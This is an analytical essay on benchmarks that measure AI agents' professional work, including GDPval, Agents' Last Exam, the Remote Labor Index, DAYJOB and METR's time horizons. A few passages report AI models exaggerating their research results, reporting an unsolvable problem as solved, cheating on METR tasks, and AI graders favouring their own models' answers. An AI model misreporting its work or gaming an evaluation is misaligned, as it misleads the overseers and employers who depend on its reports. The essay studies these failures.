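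#### How bad are the losses?

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of their ratings, these experts thought the model's work was better than the professional's. Most often, they judged it acceptable but not as good. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all the ratings were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

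GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up no more than about 2% of its output. A firm that sent out 1,000 pieces of this work a week without checking them could expect up to 18 such failures. GPT-5.5 loses far less often, but its score doesn't show whether catastrophic failures have fallen as quickly as minor flaws, because a model could win more comparisons by tidying its spreadsheets while still recommending fraud as often as before.

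#### What the tasks leave out

GDPval gives a model everything it needs at the start. Experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, private information, specialised company software or communication with other people. To see how much the full brief helped, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

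The model also gets one attempt, with no client to question a draft or change the instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval tasks start after someone has decided on the right approach, such as writing a legal brief.

The models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Results also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that different occupations produce different types of file, so the gap may reflect the tasks as much as the format. Still, it shows that an average across 44 occupations can mislead an employer who needs only one of them.

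### The cost and time of checking

OpenAI announced that models could complete GDPval tasks about 100 times faster than experts and at about a hundredth of the cost. Those figures include only the model's running time and fees. When a person also had to check the work, the original study found almost no savings.

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, which cost $361 in wages. Checking the model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a procedure in which the professional has the model try once, checks the result and does the whole task themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected time is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*, where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time for checking, *H* is the professional's time to do the task and *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough. They used the model's win rate for *w*.

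For GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

The professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. If the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast and its cost falls by a factor of 1.63. With the much weaker GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been quicker working alone.

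A better model makes the professional faster, but the gain is limited. Putting GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the same formula, with the other numbers unchanged, gives a speedup of about 2.3 times. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, close to the fourfold limit in the earlier table on bottlenecks.

The formula underestimates the savings from AI in some ways. It treats every losing document as useless, although many were acceptable and a professional could repair them instead of starting again. It also ignores the time that firms already spend reviewing people's work. But it overestimates the savings by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses. In medicine or law, one such mistake could cancel the savings from hundreds of tasks.

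### GDPval-AA, which compares models with each other

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so the most recent GDPval scores come from an AI grader. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which gives models the 220 public tasks, a web browser and a command line. The grader compares two models' results, which are not labelled with the model that produced them.

The firm turns the results into scores on the Elo system, which was invented for chess. A model gains points by winning comparisons, and gains more when the opponent is highly rated. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *A* is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)) of its comparisons with a model rated *B*, counting a tie as half a win. Version 2.1 sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it. The last column of this table applies the formula to the current scores.

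| Model | Elo score | Expected share against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | 82% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | 79% |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1809 | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 | 68% |

The margin of error on the leading scores is about 25 points either way, so the top three models are effectively tied. No OpenAI model is in the top 15, although OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads the models it tested on GDPval v2. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so both results could be right.

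An Elo score of 1866 compares a model only with other models, because the contest includes no human work. The scores could be the same whether every model was far worse than a professional or far better.

In July, on an earlier version of GDPval-AA, Claude Fable 5 scored 266 points more than GPT-5.5, which means it should have won about 82% of their comparisons. GPT-5.5 had already matched or beaten professionals 84.9% of the time. It is plausible that Fable 5 would do better still, but this assumes that the AI grader judges work as human experts would. OpenAI still recommends human graders, although its own AI grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as two experts agreed with each other (71%). That grader ran on GPT-5 and was less accurate when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models tend to favour their own answers.

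### Contests with doctors

Medicine offers a firmer standard than a grader's preference, because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. In June 2025 Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, a system that diagnosed difficult cases four times as accurately as a group of doctors. Harsha Nori and colleagues describe the experiment in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

One study used 304 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series in which specialists work through unusually puzzling diagnoses. A doctor or AI system started with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before settling on a diagnosis. One language model had the full case file and revealed only the findings that the doctor or AI system requested. Another compared the final answer with the published diagnosis. Each test had a price, so ordering all of them would be expensive.

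MAI-DxO makes a single model play a panel of five doctors, who keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for mistakes. Using OpenAI's o3 model, the panel diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, and a more expensive arrangement reached 85.5%. The 21 human doctors, who practised in the United States and Britain, averaged 20%. The panel also spent 20% less on tests than the human doctors. Its main benefit was lower cost, because o3 alone was almost as accurate but spent more than three times as much.

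The fourfold advantage is a poor estimate of the difference between AI and doctors in ordinary practice. The doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI tools, a restriction no hospital would impose. Every patient had a rare or confusing illness, and the doctors were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. This choice of patients also meant that the experiment could not measure how often the system would alarm a healthy person or order tests for a cold.

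Peer-reviewed studies with looser restrictions found smaller gaps, but AI usually stayed ahead. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 20 doctors 302 cases from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses for each. The doctors' lists included the right diagnosis 33.6% of the time without help, 44.4% when they could use search engines and standard medical references, and 51.7% when they could use Google's model. The model alone reached 59.1%. Access to references closed about two-fifths of the gap between unaided doctors and the model, though a list of ten is a much easier target than the single diagnosis Microsoft required.

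Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open*. All 50 doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access evidently did not get its full benefit, so an employer cannot assume that a professional working with AI will do at least as well as the AI alone.

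These studies all used written cases prepared for teaching or testing. Peter Brodeur and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, which they first posted in December 2024 and later extended to real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors the same records from several points in each patient's visit, and other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing their source. The model did better than both doctors, especially at the start of the visit, when the records contained the least information. But nurses and doctors had written those records after seeing the patients, so the study didn't test whether the model could notice that a patient looked pale or was hiding a symptom.

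## Tests on whole projects and office workflows

GDPval gives a model a detailed brief and almost everything needed to follow it. Managers and clients often give professionals only a sentence or two, a folder of files and a deadline. Several newer benchmarks test agents on this kind of work. On most of them, the best agents fully complete between about 15% and 50% of the projects, whereas GPT-5.5 had a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval. The gap is due partly to stricter marking and partly to harder work.

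### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, published Agents' Last Exam in June. More than 250 professionals supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, some of them variants of the same project, in 55 fields that range from finance and law to brain imaging and game design. The team based the fields on O*NET and left out industries whose main work isn't digital. It published only about a tenth of the tasks so that developers couldn't train models on the rest.

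Each task has to use the software a professional would use, end in a complete piece of work and have a result that a program can check. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small a job to qualify, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another qualified because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out of every frame and match the colours. Designing an original game failed the last requirement because there was no way to check whether the design was right. Rebuilding an existing game met it because a program can make the same moves in both versions and compare the results.

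The agent works on a remote computer that holds the input files and software, but it cannot see the correct answer. When it finishes, a script scores the result from 0 to 1. Most scripts first check a requirement that the result must meet to score above zero. For example, if an agent writes instructions for a machine tool, any collision reduces the score to zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurately the tool cuts the part. Other scripts compare spreadsheets figure by figure and allow small differences. For a minority of tasks, such as those involving video clips, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

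These rules make the scoring consistent, but they exclude work whose quality is a matter of judgement. For example, the tasks include reconstructing Apple's 2024 accounts from its filings but could not include advising a client whether to buy Apple shares.

The public tasks fall into three tiers, with a small overlap. "Near-Term" has 67 tasks that agents could already partly complete, "Full-Spectrum" has 55 tasks covering every field, and "Last-Exam" has the 38 hardest. In June the best combination of model and harness was GPT-5.5 in Codex, which fully completed 38.1% of the Near-Term tasks, 22.7% of the Full-Spectrum tasks and none of the Last-Exam tasks, though a few other combinations completed one.

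Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent that passes these exams is ready for sustained work in the relevant profession. This is too strong, at least for law. Of the 122 tasks in the current public version, 19 come from business and finance but only two from law. One of the sample law tasks is to calculate fees from a billing register.

### Full passes and partial credit

Three published results from this benchmark are all correct but differ widely because they measure different things. The average full pass rate on the hardest tier was below 1%, the best system in June scored 24.0%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September.

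The figure below 1% is the share of the 38 hardest tasks that earned full credit, averaged over many combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.5 in Codex earned full credit on 24.0% of all 152 public tasks. Astra's 59.3% is its average score on the public tasks, including partial credit for unfinished or flawed work.

The 59.3% in OpenAI's launch results includes partial credit, although OpenAI did not label it that way. The same table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 53.6%, which Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reports as that model's average score, alongside a full pass rate of 30.6%. Berkeley RDI co-leads the benchmark. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund it, lists both an average score and a full pass rate for Astra on its archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*. The full pass rate was 34.2%.

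Astra led GPT-5.5 in Codex by about 8 points in full pass rate and 11 points in average score. The archived leaderboard gives GPT-5.5 a full pass rate of 26.6%, slightly above the June figure of 24.0%, and an average score of 47.9%. Comparing the June figure with Astra's 59.3% would wrongly suggest that agents improved by 35 points over the summer, because the first is a full pass rate and the second is an average score.

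The two measures can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose an accountancy firm gives both agents the same five jobs and scores each job out of 100.

| Job | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | 100 | 100 |
| Tax return | 90 | 100 |
| Cash forecast | 90 | 20 |
| Loan memo | 80 | 0 |
| Audit file | 80 | 0 |
| **Average score** | **88** | **44** |
| **Full pass rate** | **20%** | **40%** |

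Agent A has twice the average score, but Agent B completes twice as many jobs. The firm would prefer Agent A if an accountant could find and fix its mistakes in a few minutes. It might prefer Agent B if the missing 10% of Agent A's tax return were a client's undeclared income, or if finding each mistake meant redoing the job.

Astra's average score on the tasks it failed shows how close it came to completing them. That average follows from the other two figures because every completed task earns full credit.

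| Tier | Full pass rate | Average score | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 52.2% | 82.3% | 63% |
| Full-Spectrum | 30.9% | 51.8% | 30% |
| Last-Exam | 10.5% | 27.4% | 19% |
| All public tasks | 34.2% | 59.3% | 38% |

On the easiest tier, a professional could probably use much of Astra's unfinished work. On the hardest tier, Astra completed four of the 38 tasks but usually achieved little. In June, no system had completed more than one.

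The public tasks have since changed. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, GPT-6 Astra fully completes 42.6% of the 122 tasks in the new version. The same model scored 34.2% on the earlier version, so a rise between versions is not evidence of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra now has the highest full pass rate at 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%.

That lead is uncertain. IBTimes UK reports that the leaderboard excluded nine of Fable's tasks because a substitute model had worked on them, which leaves 113. If Fable failed all nine, its rate over all 122 tasks would be about 43%, and if it completed them, about 51%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead by 5.5 points on average score.

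### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do real freelance work well enough for a paying client to accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The projects cover architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps.

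Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent meets this standard. According to Scale Labs, three evaluators vote on each project, and they agree 94.4% of the time.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newest figures from Scale Labs are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.92% for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 automated 51 of the 240 projects and Astra automated 50.

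Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. For the round that included Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, it also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

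The example projects show why most of the work still fails. One client wanted a model of an existing engagement ring with a different shape of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work, then found that a builder couldn't use the model.

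The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match people's overall verdicts on earlier models, then used it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the 
judge accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To detect the false bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project and examine it, and agents do that kind of computer work badly.

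GPT-5.5 did very well on GDPval but matched or beat professionals in only about 6% of these projects. Both benchmarks count work that people judge at least as good as a professional's, so the difference must come mainly from the work rather than the marking. Many of the freelance projects are visual and need specialised software, while GDPval is mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Longer projects were not harder for the agents, which suggests that the type of work matters more than its length.

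An automation rate of 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of an accountant's work AI could do, because it covers tasks such as animating advertisements, which accountants rarely do. The rate is more relevant to the claim of generality, because a system that was professional-grade across all occupations would also have to produce animation that clients accept.

The benchmark could also make AI look more capable than it is. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) of Epoch AI reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a benchmark called APEX-Agents. They expected AI that improves on all three to be more useful in practice, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

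### Short requests with hidden problems

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work out what a job involves. Surge AI, the data-labelling company that managed some of Microsoft's raters, built 50 tasks in health care and 80 in finance. The requests average 49 words in health care and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval. The agent also gets about 20 files, many of them irrelevant, whereas GDPval usually supplies one or none. Surge AI's experts estimated that a professional would need an average of about 14 hours for a health care task and 17 for a finance task.

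In one task, a fund manager's new client is waiting for its first reports, and a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send them. The task's 13 files include a share price in South African cents that someone entered as rand. A rand is 100 cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing mistakes and recommended holding the reports, but it missed this one and wrote that it had found no other reason for delay.

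In another, a clinician wants a quick opinion on blood tests before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a facial weakness that is usually temporary. The records also include neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery and a stroke. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a blood vessel problem but concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary", and agreed that the patient could go home. A Grok model given the same records recommended emergency tests.

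An agent passes only if its work meets every criterion on an expert's list, which typically has about 50. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 24.7% of its attempts in health care and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra passed 11.6% and 21.5%. The median pass rates across the 30 systems tested were 0.6% and 2.5%.

This standard is strict. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 50 criteria would meet all of them only about 22% of the time. Finley and colleagues found that Opus 5.5's pass rates rise to 62.4% and 58.3% if an attempt has to meet only 90% of the criteria to pass. They did not report how often a professional's work would pass, so some of the failures may be ones that employers tolerate from people.

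A lower threshold would also pass work with serious mistakes, because every criterion counts equally. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error but tell the colleague to release the reports as soon as someone confirmed which currency the price was in. The agent could meet 19 of the 20 criteria, and the client could still receive the wrong valuation.

Claude Opus 4.8 marked all the attempts, and models from Anthropic, its developer, came first and third overall. The Center for AI Safety's experiment suggests that an AI judge may be too generous to strong models. The judge in DAYJOB had an easier task, since it checked specific statements and had to cite evidence for each verdict. If it was still too generous, the true pass rates are even lower than those reported.

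### Law, banking and office software

APEX-Agents tests AI agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, in a simulated office with files and several applications. In the original study, *APEX-Agents* (2026), the best system in January was Gemini 3 Flash, which completed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. Mercor (2026), the company behind the benchmark, revised it in September after finding that some tasks had not been specific enough, which may explain some of the failures in January. The new version has 80 tasks for each profession, and its AI judge gives no credit for "scattergunning", or offering several answers in the hope that one is right.

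GPT-6.2 Astra passes Harvey's legal benchmark about 15% of the time. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that it passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost. In the version of the benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, one material factual error reduces the main score to zero. Law firms would probably agree with this rule, because a false citation can discredit an otherwise good brief.

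GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of office workflows. That was more than double the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out less than two months earlier. OpenAI also reported 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 26.9% for Claude Opus 5.

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well agents operate a computer through its screen on 108 long workflows. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% under the same rules, which give partial credit and include only the workflows that can run without internet access. Snorkel AI, which counts only workflows completed entirely correctly, lists Opus 5 at 44.3%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of workflows, but a score above 70% doesn't mean that an agent can finish seven out of ten office tasks.

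### Open-ended research

Most of these benchmarks have a correct answer or a finished example to compare with. Research questions often have neither, and two studies in 2026 tested whether agents could make progress on them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. They spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models' reports exaggerated their results. Two newer models, which already had information about the human method, did better but did not fully match it.

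Kirgis and colleagues had published a similar study in July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two questions from still-unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

These are very small samples, and Epoch AI set a high standard, since most professional researchers would not invent a leading training method either. The results are weak evidence of whether AI can do an ordinary professional's work, but they suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at deciding which ones are worth running or what the results prove. A consultant needs similar judgement to decide whether an analysis answers the client's question.

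### Why agents fail

Agents seem to fail more often because they misunderstand the work than because they carry it out badly. Sun and colleagues classified the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. In about three-quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. They concluded that agents mainly lack specialised knowledge.

Trouble using software may explain some of those wrong approaches. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, but agents usually wrote their own scripts instead of opening the program. An agent that did this because it had trouble with the program would also appear to have chosen the wrong approach.

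Agents also make correct calculations from incorrect inputs. In one DAYJOB task, Grok 4.6 advised a furniture retailer to borrow money for a new shop. In the forecasts it relied on, customers' returns at five shops had been added to sales instead of subtracted. With the correct figures, the loan would break the company's agreement with its lender. In another task, Qwen 3.8 Max compared the cost of printing cheques in-house with outsourcing. It included electronic payments in its count of cheques for 2025, which gave 2,838 instead of 138, and recommended outsourcing, which would have cost more. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the rest of the analysis is consistent, so a reviewer has to check the original files.

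Poor visual checking causes many of the failures in design work. A jeweller who enlarged the picture would easily see the crude prongs on the ring. The Center for AI Safety found that having a second agent inspect the work helps, but the second agent may miss the same flaws.

### Harnesses and rankings

An employer buys a harness along with a model, and the harness can change the result considerably. When Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in five harnesses, its full pass rate ranged from 19.1% to 24.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 13.2% in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival company's product. Overall, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness.

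The difference can be larger on individual tests. On MBABench 2.0, which has 101 financial modeling tasks, Snorkel AI lists Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT. Changing the harness also raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. An office that tries a model in an ordinary chat window may therefore underestimate what the model could do with better tools.

Harnesses are one reason benchmarks rank the same models differently, and the type of work is another. Claude Opus 5.5 passed more than twice as many health care attempts as GPT-6 Astra on DAYJOB, but it was only 2.4 points ahead in finance. In Snorkel AI's own tests, Gemini 4 Argon leads in law with 46.0% and Grok 4.6 leads in finance with 25.1%. A hospital and a bank could reasonably choose different models, which makes it hard to name a single best general system.

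Rankings change again when cost matters. On the archived version of Agents' Last Exam, Claude Fable 5 fully completed 25.7% of the tasks for an estimated $4,340, while the newer GPT-6 Luna completed 25% for $21. Snorkel AI warns that it may not have tested Fable 5 at its full capability, but a firm with thousands of routine jobs would consider Luna first.

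## Reliability and length of task

A firm that gives an agent thousands of routine jobs also needs to know how often it will get them right. Clients judge an accountant on consistency, because each of them receives one tax return and usually can't tell whether it is a good one. An AI system's best attempt is valuable only if someone can easily identify it. A mathematician can run a model a thousand times and keep the one proof that a computer verifies, but someone who received a thousand tax returns, only one of them correct, would still need an accountant to find it.

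### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 30 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 74% of the time (0.99^30), and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 21% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, an agent could make no more than about one mistake in 3,000 steps. The O-ring model multiplies the quality of steps in the same way.

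The result changes if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it gets a share *p* of steps right at first and repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, its final success rate per step is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

| Steps right at first | Mistakes repaired | Chance that all 30 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 74% |
| 95% | None | 21% |
| 95% | Half | 47% |
| 95% | 80% | 74% |
| 95% | 98% | 97% |

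Correcting mistakes seems to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) attributed much of the growth in model capabilities to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

But an agent can't correct every mistake. It can fix a formula before anyone opens the spreadsheet, but it may not be able to take back a payment. It may also build on a wrong assumption without noticing, as some agents did in DAYJOB. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models to answer questions about spreadsheets and documents. In 57% of them, the agent had chosen a wrong source or interpretation early and stuck with it.

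Noticing a problem doesn't help if the agent then hides it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes models that recognised a problem had no solution but still reported it as solved.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%.

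METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If two people succeeded in one hour and four hours, the task's length would be two hours.

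Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The chance is near 100% for very short tasks and falls as they get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is much shorter. The forum user tdko reported that METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon.

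*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) listed METR's 50% horizons for several well-known models. By then METR had re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of tasks, which probably explains the higher figure for GPT-5.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
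| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the slower pace and eightfold at the faster one. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend.

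A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Similarly, if an accountant's day consists of 16 separate half-hour tasks, a model needs to be very reliable at half-hour tasks to do that day's work, but it doesn't need an eight-hour horizon.

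### How certain are the horizons?

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a range of 5 to 66 hours, and METR could not set a firm upper limit because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee reported that METR's David Rein has stressed this imprecision. In May 2026, when METR published its first result for Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

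The lengths of the long tasks are partly estimated. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* had raised a similar objection to the first version of the set, in which only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons.

METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, about 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. According to Metavert, METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

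The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals. The doubling time could also change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

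A doubling may also be easier at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

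### Tidy tasks and real ones

METR's tasks are tidier than most professional work. They have clear instructions and need no background knowledge of a client or project, and a program can score the results. According to METR's own list of differences, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, few of the tasks punish a single mistake and none involves working with other agents. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

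Witkin is right that a software horizon can't be read as a horizon for law or accountancy. But METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with horizons of different lengths. He therefore goes too far in concluding that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examined abilities that bear on AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that needed judgement. In one exercise, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline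 above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. This suggests that judgement is improving too, although METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI has measured agents' success on its researchers' real assignments. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. Some work that looked complete contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

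In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from inside AI companies to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure allows for assignments that were ambiguous or impossible. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are now 33 times as long as the real tasks AI can do at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google.

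Part of that gap comes from different ways of measuring length. METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap, probably because real work is messier. That remaining gap is a serious problem for anyone who expects a model with a long horizon to do an accountant's projects, but it doesn't make METR's trend wrong. OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement on real work.

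### Is the chance of failure constant?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how success falls with length. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where minutes again mean a person's time. Success then halves whenever the task grows by a fixed amount, in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

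success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. The longest task that an agent can complete with probability *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). For a horizon of 16 hours, the model gives these results:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 25% | 32 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | About 5 hours |
| 90% | About 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 95% | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
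| 99% | About 14 minutes |

An agent that finishes half of all two-day projects might therefore be reliable enough to work unsupervised only on 15-minute tasks. Few employers would accept an accountant who failed half the time, so the 50% horizon alone greatly overstates the work they could hand over to an agent.

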